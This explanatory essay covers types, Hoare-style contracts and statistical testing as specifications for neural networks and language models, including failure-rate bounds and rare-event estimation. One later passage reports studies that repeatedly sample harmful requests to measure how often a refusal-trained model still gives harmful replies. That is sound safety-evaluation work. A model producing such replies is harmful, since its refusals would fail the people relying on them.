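# Input-output contracts and types as specifications for learned components

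## What does a type promise about a function, and what changes when the function is learned?

A function takes an input and returns an output. Most programming languages let programmers give a function a type, a short description of which values may go in and which may come out. A contract is a fuller description, consisting of a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the output must meet whenever the precondition holds. Types and contracts let programmers use code without reading it, and since the late 1960s computer scientists have worked out how to prove that code satisfies them.

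Many programs now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Examples include language models and neural networks that read handwritten digits. The rest of the program calls them like any other function. Machine Learning Times' *Machine Learning Models are Missing Contracts* describes companies that keep pretrained models in their codebases or release them for other people's programs to call, and it complains that these models lack contracts. Whether they can have contracts depends on what a contract means in ordinary code.

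### A claim about every input

The notation f : A → B means that f takes an element of A and returns an element of B. Read literally, it is a claim about all of A at once:

for every x in A, f(x) is in B.

The set A is the domain. A claim of this shape is a universal guarantee, covering every input in A, including those nobody has tried. It can still be weak. The absolute value function `abs` has type Int → Int (integers to integers), but so does a function that always returns −7.

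Refinement types make more precise claims by narrowing an ordinary type with a logical condition, as in the even integers. *The Design and Implementation of Typed Scheme* (2011) traces the idea to Freeman and Pfenning in 1991. In the notation of *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025), {x:b | p} stands for the values of type b that satisfy the condition p. The natural numbers, Nat, are then {v:Int | 0 ≤ v}, and *Local Refinement Typing* (2017) gives `abs` the type Int → Nat. The function returns n if 0 ≤ n, and 0 − n otherwise. A type checker turns these two cases into the formulas "if 0 ≤ n then 0 ≤ n" and "if n < 0 then 0 ≤ 0 − n", and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides such formulas automatically. Both are true of every integer, so the checker has established the type for the whole domain without running `abs`.

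A function that always returns 5 also has type Int → Nat, so the output's condition needs to mention the input. For a function that adds one, the type is x:Int → {v:Int | v = x + 1}. Type theorists call this a dependent type, since the type of the result depends on the value of the argument. With P for the condition on the input and Q for the condition that ties the output to it, the general form is

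x:{v:A | P(v)} → {y:B | Q(x, y)}

which means: for every x in A, if P(x) then Q(x, f(x)).

This claim is older than refinement types. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that puts a precondition before a program and a description of the result after it, now known as a Hoare triple. If the program is the single statement y := f(x), the triple is

P(x) {y := f(x)} Q(x, y)

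and since nothing in it fixes x, it covers the same inputs as the refinement type and makes the same demand on the outputs.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, adopted the logic almost unchanged and added a division of labour. In one of his examples, a person sending a parcel by courier in Paris must bring one that weighs at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing to a sender whose parcel is too big. In Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, the caller's duties follow the word `require` and the routine's duties follow `ensure`.

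### The integer square root

Python's *math.integer module* has a small helper function with a contract of this kind in its comments. The precondition is 2⁶² ≤ n < 2⁶⁴. The postcondition is that the returned integer a satisfies (a − 1)² < n < (a + 1)², or in other words that a lies within 1 of the true square root of n. As a refinement type:

n:{v:Int | 2⁶² ≤ v < 2⁶⁴} → {a:Int | (a − 1)² < n < (a + 1)²}

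The postcondition sometimes lets the helper return more than one answer. When n = 99, whose root is about 9.95, both 9 and 10 meet the condition, but when n = 81 only 9 does.

The caller is `isqrt`, the public function that returns the integer part of a square root. Given a positive number below 2⁶⁴, it shifts the number left by an even number of binary places so that the result is between 2⁶² and 2⁶⁴. It then calls the helper and shifts the answer back by half as many places. The result, a, is within 1 of the input's square root, so the integer part must be a or a − 1. If a² exceeds the input, `isqrt` subtracts 1. It has no loop to refine the answer further and doesn't handle an answer that is off by 2. Its author could have written it without knowing that the helper uses Newton's method.

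Neither the caller nor the helper tests the precondition. The caller doesn't need to, because the shift already puts the number in range. For Meyer, a client must guarantee the precondition, and testing for it is only one way to do so. He also forbids the routine to test for it again, arguing that redundant checks add complexity and so cause bugs. As a result, anything can happen when an input is outside the domain. Given n = 5, the current helper would try to read an entry 64 places before the start of its lookup table.

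The domain holds about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers, so we rely on a proof that the function meets its contract. The comments in Python's source sketch one. The full algorithm improves its approximation step by step, and the sketch shows that if the approximation is within 1 of the root of a shortened version of n before a step, it is within 1 of the root of a longer version after it. The number of steps is known in advance, and the last step uses n itself. The comments also link to a computer-checked proof of the algorithm, written in the proof language Lean. A refinement type checker might not have been able to prove the contract unaided. The conditions in *Refinement Types* (2020), a tutorial, come from logics that a solver can always decide, mainly arithmetic in which variables are never multiplied together, and the square root contract multiplies a by itself. Other tools can prove such contracts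 automatically. *Formal Verification of a State-of-the-Art Integer Square Root* reports an automatic proof for the equivalent routine in GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, whose C code relies on deliberate overflows and constants that seem unexplained.

### Checking each call, and who is at fault

Where no proof exists, a program can test the contract every time it calls the function. *Programming with contracts in Nickel* (Hamdaoui, 2021) describes how this works in Nickel, a configuration language. A function with the contract Str → Num should take a string and return a number. The interpreter can't test this when the programmer defines the function, because the function does nothing until it receives an argument. On each call, the interpreter tests the argument, runs the function, and tests the result. It reports that the caller is at fault if the argument is the number 0, and that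 the function is at fault if it receives the string "a" and returns it unchanged. Meyer likewise treats a broken precondition as a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition as a bug in the routine.

These checks cover only the calls that happen, but they guarantee a property of every value returned. *The Design and Implementation of Typed Scheme* has a function `just-even` that returns its argument if the argument is even and raises an error otherwise, so every number it returns is even. The same approach would work on a square root routine of unknown quality, adding two multiplications and two comparisons per call. The caller would then get an error instead of a wrong answer, which is often better, but this requires a postcondition that a program can evaluate.

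A programmer can also assume a type without proving or checking it. Liquid Haskell, the refinement type checker in *Refinement-Types Driven Development*, takes any signature that begins with `assume` as true and uses it in proofs about the rest of the program. In practice, people often treat a trained model's type the same way, even if they don't write `assume`.

By default, Eiffel checks preconditions but not postconditions. Meyer argues that a developer who releases a library has reason to trust it, whereas the application that calls it is new and probably has bugs. A learned component deserves more suspicion than the code that calls it, so checking its postconditions matters more.

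### Termination

Hoare's division program finds a quotient and a remainder by repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves, with no precondition, that on completion x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. If y is 0, the loop subtracts zero forever. The proof is still correct, because the triple only concerns what holds if the program finishes, and Hoare says explicitly that his rules give no basis for proving that it will.

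Types have the same gap. *Refinement Reflection* (2016) raises it for Haskell, where a computation that never returns counts as a member of every type, which could make any proof suspect. The usual solution is to show separately that the program stops, which sometimes requires a stronger precondition. For example, a function that counts down to zero reaches it from 5 but not from −1, so its precondition must exclude negative numbers.

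### Replacing one function with another

A contract also determines which replacements are safe. Hoare noted that a maintainer may swap a subroutine for any other that meets the same criterion of correctness. Liskov and Wing's *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994) made the rule precise for object-oriented programs, where code written for one type of object may receive an object of a more specialised type. The replacement's precondition may be weaker than the original's, and its postcondition may be stronger. If the original has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the replacement has P′ and Q′, then P must imply P′ and Q′ must imply Q.

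Liskov and Wing's warning about ordinary types applies directly to learned components. A stack returns the newest item and a queue returns the oldest, but both can have `put` and `get` operations with identical types, so ordinary typing rules would let either replace the other. A program that expects a stack will probably fail if it gets a queue. Liskov and Wing also forbid a replacement from raising kinds of error that the original did not, since callers will not be ready for them. Wrapping a function in a check that can raise a new kind of error therefore changes its contract with callers.

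Python's square root helper went through such a replacement. Dickinson (2022) proposed speeding it up with a lookup table and a 32-bit return type in place of a 64-bit one, for a gain of a little over 10 per cent. CPython's *Streamline isqrt fast path* records that the change was made, with a table replacing two of the four divisions. The precondition and the bound on the answer stayed the same, but the smaller return type added a promise. For the very largest inputs, the old postcondition permits the answer 2³², which is one more than 32 bits can hold, so Dickinson had to trace the code on those inputs to show that it never gives that answer. The input n = 5 is outside the domain, so neither version breaks the contract when the old code returns 67,108,864 and the new code reads memory it should not.

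Assigning blame is harder when a specialised version of a function replaces the original. If the new version has a stricter precondition, a caller who followed the original contract can violate it, and a naive checker will blame the caller. The fault lies in the relation between the two contracts. *Behavioral Contracts and Behavioral Subtyping* found that no contract-checking tool at the time assigned blame correctly in such cases.

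### A trained digit classifier

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) shows the type of a digit classifier in Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks. The classifier takes an image, represented as a 28 by 28 table of numbers, and returns 10 numbers, one score for each digit. Vehicle has dependent types, which can include these sizes, so the type checker can reject a program that passes in a 32 by 32 image before the program runs.

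The network satisfies this type on every image, and we can tell without looking at its trained values. A neural network is a fixed graph of arithmetic operations, so a graph with ten output nodes always produces ten numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts from a network that first computes 2x + 1 and then takes the larger of that result and 0. Training would adjust the 2 and the 1 but not the second operation, so no amount of training could make the output negative.

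Classifiers usually end in an operation called softmax, which supports a stronger promise. It replaces each raw score xᵢ with

exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(x₁₀)).

Exponentials are positive and each numerator is one of the terms in the denominator, so each result lies between 0 and 1. All ten results share the denominator, so they add up to 1. The postcondition "ten probabilities that sum to 1" then holds for every image, at least in exact arithmetic. The computation also always terminates, because the graph has no loops. In recurrent networks, which appear to have loops, the number of repetitions is the length of the input.

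All of this was true before training began. A network with random weights has the same type, and so does a function that always returns ten scores of 0.1. The type therefore contains no information about what training achieved. In particular, it doesn't guarantee that the score for 7 is the highest when the picture shows a 7.

The missing postcondition is that the highest score belongs to the digit drawn in x. For the square root, Q was a line of algebra, but here it would need a mathematical definition of "the digit drawn in x", which nobody has. Albarghouthi points out that people train networks for tasks like this because they cannot write the task down, which makes proving full correctness unrealistic. The precondition is also hard to define. The type admits every 28 by 28 table of numbers, most of which are meaningless noise, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that the set of inputs a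 network will meet in operation usually has no precise definition either. Researchers have instead proved narrower properties that they can define, for instance that small changes to a given image do not change its label. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) derives a precondition from the trained network, for use in deciding which predictions to trust. This reverses the usual order, in which someone states the contract before building the component to meet it.

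A caller of the digit classifier can still skip some work. It can look up the score for 9 without checking that there is one, and it can treat the scores as probabilities in later arithmetic. Unlike `isqrt`, though, it cannot rely on the answer to guarantee its own correctness. When the classifier reads a 7 as a 1, the caller has supplied a valid image and the network has returned ten probabilities. Neither has broken the contract, so neither is to blame under it. Meyer, who disliked redundant checks, conceded that without assertions "defensive programming may be the only reasonable approach".

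The lack of a postcondition also makes it hard to judge whether one network can replace another. A retrained classifier has exactly the same type as the old one, just as a stack and a queue can share a type but behave differently. The only criterion available is that the new network agree with the old one on every image. Albarghouthi writes this as a contract and considers it highly unlikely that two different networks would ever meet it. It would also be a strange requirement, since it would prevent the new network from correcting the old one's mistakes.

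### When the output is a random draw

The digit classifier at least gives one answer per image. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Using these probabilities, the program running the model draws a token at random, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, so f(x) no longer stands for a single value.

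The accurate type is f : Prompt → Dist(Text), a function from prompts to probability distributions over texts. With this type, the model is an ordinary function again. But the caller receives only one text drawn from the distribution, and the postcondition Q is a condition on texts, so the contract's writer has to choose how Q applies to a randomly drawn text.

The strict choice requires Q(x, y) to hold for every x that satisfies P and every y with a probability above zero under f(x). A caller could rely on this just as `isqrt` relies on its helper. But language models use softmax to turn scores into token probabilities, and since an exponential is never zero, every token has some chance of coming next. If the program draws from the full distribution, every text up to the length limit is a possible reply to every prompt, so the strict contract holds only for conditions that all texts satisfy.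 To guarantee a stronger condition, the program must set some of the probabilities to zero before it draws, or test the reply afterwards and reject it if it fails.

The other choice is to require that, for every x satisfying P, a reply drawn from f(x) satisfies Q with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. This guarantee still applies to every prompt that satisfies P. It is easy to confuse with the kind of average a test gives, such as Q holding for 99 per cent of replies across typical traffic. A model could meet that average and still fail every time on one prompt in a hundred.

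Probabilistic guarantees also weaken when calls are chained. Under Hoare's rule of composition, if the postcondition of one program is the precondition of the next, running both takes the first precondition to the last postcondition, and this guarantee does not weaken as the chain grows. When each step may fail with some probability, the allowed failure probabilities add up, so ten steps with δ = 0.01 each guarantee only a 90 per cent chance that the whole chain succeeds. A thousand independent calls that each succeed with probability 0.999 have about a 37 per cent chance of all succeeding.

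A program can avoid the random draw by always taking the most likely token, which in theory makes f(x) a single text again. In practice, the same network can still give different results on different machines. Cordeiro and colleagues list several reasons, including the order in which parallel processors add rounded numbers. Even if the results never varied, the strict contract would still need a proof for every prompt.

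A stated probability also changes how blame is assigned. If the contract allows a share δ of replies to violate Q, a single violation does not break it. A check can reject that reply, and usually should, but it cannot show that the supplier is at fault. Somebody would have to send the same prompt many times and count the violations to show that.

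## What does a run of passed tests establish?

Developers usually test a learned component before releasing it. They draw some inputs, run the model, check each output against the postcondition and count the failures. If the inputs are drawn at random from a distribution D, a run with no failures can only support the claim that the model's failure rate on D is below some p. It doesn't show that the contract holds, because the contract requires the model to satisfy the postcondition on every input in the domain.

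The gap between these claims comes from the size of the domain. If Python's square root helper failed on exactly one of the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers in its domain, a billion random tests would have about one chance in 14 billion of finding it. Testing every number at a billion per second would take about 440 years. The digit classifier's domain is far larger, with about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28 by 28 images in 256 shades of grey.

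In other kinds of engineering, one test can cover a range of conditions, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress is too high. A neural network's output usually varies continuously with its input, but it can change so steeply that passing a test on one image doesn't guarantee passing on a nearly identical one.

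A single counterexample refutes the universal claim, but a model that fails one test in 5,000 may well still have a failure rate below 0.1 per cent.

### The bound after n clean tests

Let p be the probability that an input drawn from D makes the model fail. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 per cent, a run of 3,000 tests is clean about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For any higher p, a clean run is even less likely. A tester who sees one can therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, every p that would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

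p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Clean tests | Failure rate still possible | Failures possible in a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,990 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a program that calls the model a million times may still get about 1,000 wrong answers. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion calls takes about three billion tests without a failure. If one of n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

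The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower or zero. The 95 per cent means that testers who follow this method will report a bound below the true rate at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular model meets the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

### Stopping early

Testers often watch results arrive and stop when they are satisfied. In many statistical procedures this invalidates the stated confidence, because someone who looks often enough will eventually see a lucky streak. The zero-failure bound doesn't have this problem. Take a model with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent. The bound is wrong only if it drops below 0.1 per cent, which requires the model to pass its first 2,995 tests. This happens less than 5 per cent of the time, however the tester decides when to stop.

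Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, prove the same result with a running score. To test the hypothesis that the pass rate is at most τ, they start the score at 1, multiply it by 1/τ after each pass, and set it to zero after a failure. If the hypothesis is true, the score cannot grow on average. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that such a score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so a tester can reject the hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 20. After t passes in a row, this rules out every pass rate below 0.05^(1/t), which is one minus the bound derived above.

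Wang and colleagues tested whether training a judge model on transcripts of debates had made it worse at related questions. They first searched for paraphrases of a question that exposed a decline. If they found none, they drew fresh paraphrases for the statistical test. By their formula, it takes 29 clean samples to show that at least 90 per cent of such paraphrases reveal no decline beyond a set threshold, and 299 to show it for 99 per cent. The guarantee covers only paraphrases from the generators they used.

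Stopping a test run early is different from discarding it and starting over. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If a tester discards each run that contains a failure and starts again, the chance of getting at least one clean run in 20 attempts is about 64 per cent.

### What the bound assumes

The derivation multiplies n equal probabilities, so the tests must be independent draws from D. If a tester writes 300 prompts and rewords each one ten times, the 3,000 tests may contain little more information than the original 300, for which the bound is 1 per cent.

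The model must also stay the same. Retraining it or changing its standing instructions creates a different function, so the count of passed tests restarts at zero. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about bug fixes in ordinary software. A fix can introduce a new fault of any size, and they see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

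The grader, whether a person or a program, must recognise failures. If it misses a random 20 per cent of them, the bound after 3,000 clean tests rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent. A systematic blind spot is worse, because if the grader always accepts one type of wrong answer, no number of passed tests puts a bound on how often that type occurs.

Finally, the inputs in use must resemble those in the tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Suppose that 1 test scene in 10,000 is snowy and that the model fails on every snowy scene and no others. Its failure rate on the test distribution is 0.01 per cent. There is about a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 random tests will include no snow, in which case the tester will correctly report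 a rate below 0.1 per cent on that distribution. If a fifth of the scenes in use are snowy, the model will fail 200,000 times in a million, compared with at most about 1,000 at the reported rate. By Srivastava's formula, the tester would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one snowy scene.

Wang and colleagues show how much a change in the mix of inputs can lower the guaranteed pass rate. They measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of inputs. If the distributions in testing and use differ by r, the guaranteed pass rate falls by at most r. In the snow example, r is about 0.2 if nothing else changes, so the guarantee falls from 99.9 to 79.9 per cent, and the true pass rate is 80 per cent. The tests don't measure r, so someone has to justify a value for it separately.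 For a claim of one failure in a billion, r would have to be less than one in a billion, and nobody can predict a future mix of inputs that precisely.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on records of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations that people had with an earlier one. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time. The conversations still reflect how people used the earlier model, and people may use the new one differently.

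### One failure in a billion

Aircraft engineers faced very rare failures long before language models existed. A frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini don't find this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

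In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1,141,550 years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Reaching 95 per cent confidence from failure-free tests alone would take about three times as long.

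Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as they fix its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over the first six recorded stages of debugging. On a logarithmic scale, these failure rates lie roughly on a straight line, and extending it suggests that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But even if the trend continued that far, the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

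They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. Many learned components have a similar advantage, because developers can run many copies in parallel. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that people query language models billions of times a day, so three billion calls are now feasible.

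Grading three billion answers is harder. If a grader wrongly rejects one good answer in a million, it will flag 3,000 of them, and someone will have to examine each one to find out whether the run had any real failures. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reached a similar view of ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisited their argument about 20 years after they wrote it. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the testing equipment and the judgement of correct answers could be trusted.

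### What earlier evidence can add

Testers rarely start from complete ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to ask how much their prior knowledge could help. They began with a tester who has none. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again, so it needs a billion failure-free hours before it has an even chance of lasting a billion more. By the same reasoning, a model that has passed 3,000 tests has about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting through the next million calls without a failure.

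A tester with strong prior beliefs can claim more, but the claim then comes mostly from those beliefs. In one of their examples, a tester who wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe that claim before testing starts.

Such a belief could come from the record of the development process. If a method has produced n systems and all met the requirement, a tester who began with no opinion should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it too. After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure similarity between programs. For a learned component, the equivalent evidence would be that earlier models from the same training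 method met the requirement.

Another idea is to run several independently written versions and take the majority output. If their failures were independent, two versions that each failed once in 100,000 inputs would fail together once in ten billion. In experiments, the gain was much smaller than this. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

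Proofs offer a different kind of evidence, which Littlewood and Strigini emphasised more in 2011. A proof that a program has no faults, or a careful effort to remove them all, supports the claim that the program never fails, rather than any particular failure rate above zero. Suppose a tester has good grounds for giving that claim a probability of 90 per cent. If an imperfect version would fail once in 1,000 inputs, 3,000 passed tests reduce the probability that the program is imperfect from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If it would fail once in a million, the same tests leave that probability at almost 10 per cent. Nobody could defend a 90 per cent belief that a digit classifier never misreads a digit, but such a belief may be reasonable for a narrower contract that someone has proved.

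Combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but not by the several orders of magnitude that engineers often need. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry therefore barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that failure rate takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied having proposed a universal limit of this kind, though readers often thought they had. They held that what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

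### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If ordinary sampling would need too many tests, a tester can try to make failures more common. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from an altered distribution and then corrects for the change. Suppose one input in a million makes a model fail, and the altered distribution makes those inputs 10,000 times as common. About 1 per cent of the tests now fail. The tester counts each failure as 1/10,000 of a failure and recovers the original rate of one in a million. But if the altered distribution rarely produces some type of failing input, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester may not be able to tell from the sample.

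In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. They used simple random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and chose target tokens that had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ of being the model's top-ranked output. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input, then gave each method a budget of 65,536 model runs. Ordinary sampling on that budget would almost always report zero. Their importance sampling methods looked for inputs that made the target more likely, using gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the target token's score.

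Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a method that doesn't need to find a single failing input. It records the network's internal values just before the output layer, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Recombining them is valid only if the parts are independent, which a lack of correlation does not guarantee. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't search for failing inputs. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but it would be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

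Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no failing input and returns zero. They used multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. A chance of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine chances of one in ten. At each level, their algorithm keeps the internal states closest to the failure, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold for how close a state must be. It draws the copies from a smooth distribution fitted to real internal states, so errors in the fit carry over to the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates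 were penalized much more, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

Later work applied these ideas to full replies from larger models. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model trained to refuse them. When they always took the most likely token, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 per cent produced at least one. A test with one reply per prompt can therefore miss violations that appear when many people send the same prompt.

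To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal values so that it gave harmful replies more often, then corrected for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 harmless replies from the original model would only have shown that the rate was below 0.6 per cent. The method requires access to the model's internals and an altered model that produces the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. Angell and colleagues also found that innocuous rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

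*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to inputs instead. The method uses a small number of runs to learn which inputs tend to cause errors, then samples mostly from those. For models that fail on about 0.1 to 0.01 per cent of inputs, its standard error is about 1 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million runs to match that precision at a failure rate of 0.01 per cent.

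In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often language models give extremely long replies. They use multilevel splitting, with as few as 200 evaluations, on models they can only query from outside, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate prompts by using a separate language model's vocabulary to convert random numbers into strings of tokens. The results vary with the choice of that separate model, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

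In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from more queries than they test. For each query, they measure the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If p is 1 per cent, a pass/fail test would usually record a pass and miss the risk. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line that relates the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to forecast the highest p in a larger set of queries. For example, they can use 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 100,000.

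They tried this on queries that ask Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores forecast too low 72 per cent of the time.

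These forecasts depend on the line staying straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this for sets of queries up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, but a real deployment may involve billions of queries. They also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they acknowledge that attackers may instead adapt their queries to the model.

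## Can better-chosen tests establish a promise about every input?

Random tests that find no failures can show that a function's failure rate is low, but never that it is zero. Choosing the tests differently can sometimes show that it is zero. For example, a function of two 8-bit numbers has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs. If a tester runs it on all of them and every output meets the postcondition, the tester has proved that the function meets its contract. The proof assumes only that the function always gives the same output for the same input. It doesn't need a confidence level or an assumption about which inputs will occur in use.

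### Running every input

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) applied this idea to neural networks. Their example was ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its designers had computed a table of scores for each possible manoeuvre. The table took up two gigabytes, too much for practical flight hardware, so other researchers compressed it into 45 small networks that need 2.4 megabytes.

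These networks take continuous inputs such as distances and angles, so nobody can run them on every input. Jia and Rinard round each input to the nearest value on a fixed list before it reaches the network. The lists contain 32 distances, 41 angles to the other aircraft, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each of the two aircraft, giving 860,672 combinations. The larger of their two test networks ran on all of them in 0.87 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check one contract, though it had the harder task of covering the unrounded inputs.

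The proof covers the network only with the rounding step, so the aircraft has to use that step too. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) builds on the approach and notes that it can work only when the number of inputs is small. Rounding every pixel of a 28 by 28 image to black or white still leaves 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶.

### Covering the gaps between tests

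A tester who knows how fast the output can change doesn't need to round the inputs. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1 and the contract requires h(x) > 0, where h is a number computed from the output, such as its distance from a safety limit. Suppose also that h changes by at most 10 per unit of x, a bound called a Lipschitz constant.

The tester runs 100 tests spaced 0.01 apart, at 0.005, 0.015 and so on. Every x is within 0.005 of a tested point, so h(x) differs from the value there by at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. If h is above 0.05 at every tested point, it is above zero everywhere, so the 100 tests prove a contract about infinitely many inputs. A survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), contrasts such guarantees with those from random sampling, which always allow for some violations.

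*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) uses this method to prove that control systems are stable. The method is sound but not complete. If h stays above zero by only 0.01, the contract holds, but the check above may fail because some tested values are below 0.05. The tester then needs a grid five times finer. If the contract lets h touch zero and h does, no grid may be fine enough.

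The number of tests also grows with the number of inputs. At 100 points per axis, two inputs need 10,000 tests and five need 10¹⁰. The required margin grows too, because the middle of a grid cell is farther from the tested points with more inputs. With five inputs and straight-line distances, the margin rises from 0.05 to about 0.11. Halving the spacing to compensate multiplies the number of tests by 32.

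The bound on the rate must be proved separately. The steepest change seen in testing can't serve as the bound, because a steeper one may lie between two tested points. Preciado calculates the bound from the system's formulas. For a neural network, a common method is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, which requires the weights.

A rate bound helps because it means an error at one point must extend to nearby points. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, proves this for a simulator and the system it imitates. Suppose both change at a rate of at most 10 and they disagree by 0.5 at some point. The disagreement can shrink by at most 20 per unit of distance, so it is still at least 0.1 everywhere within 0.02 of that point. Without a rate bound, the region containing an error can be arbitrarily small.

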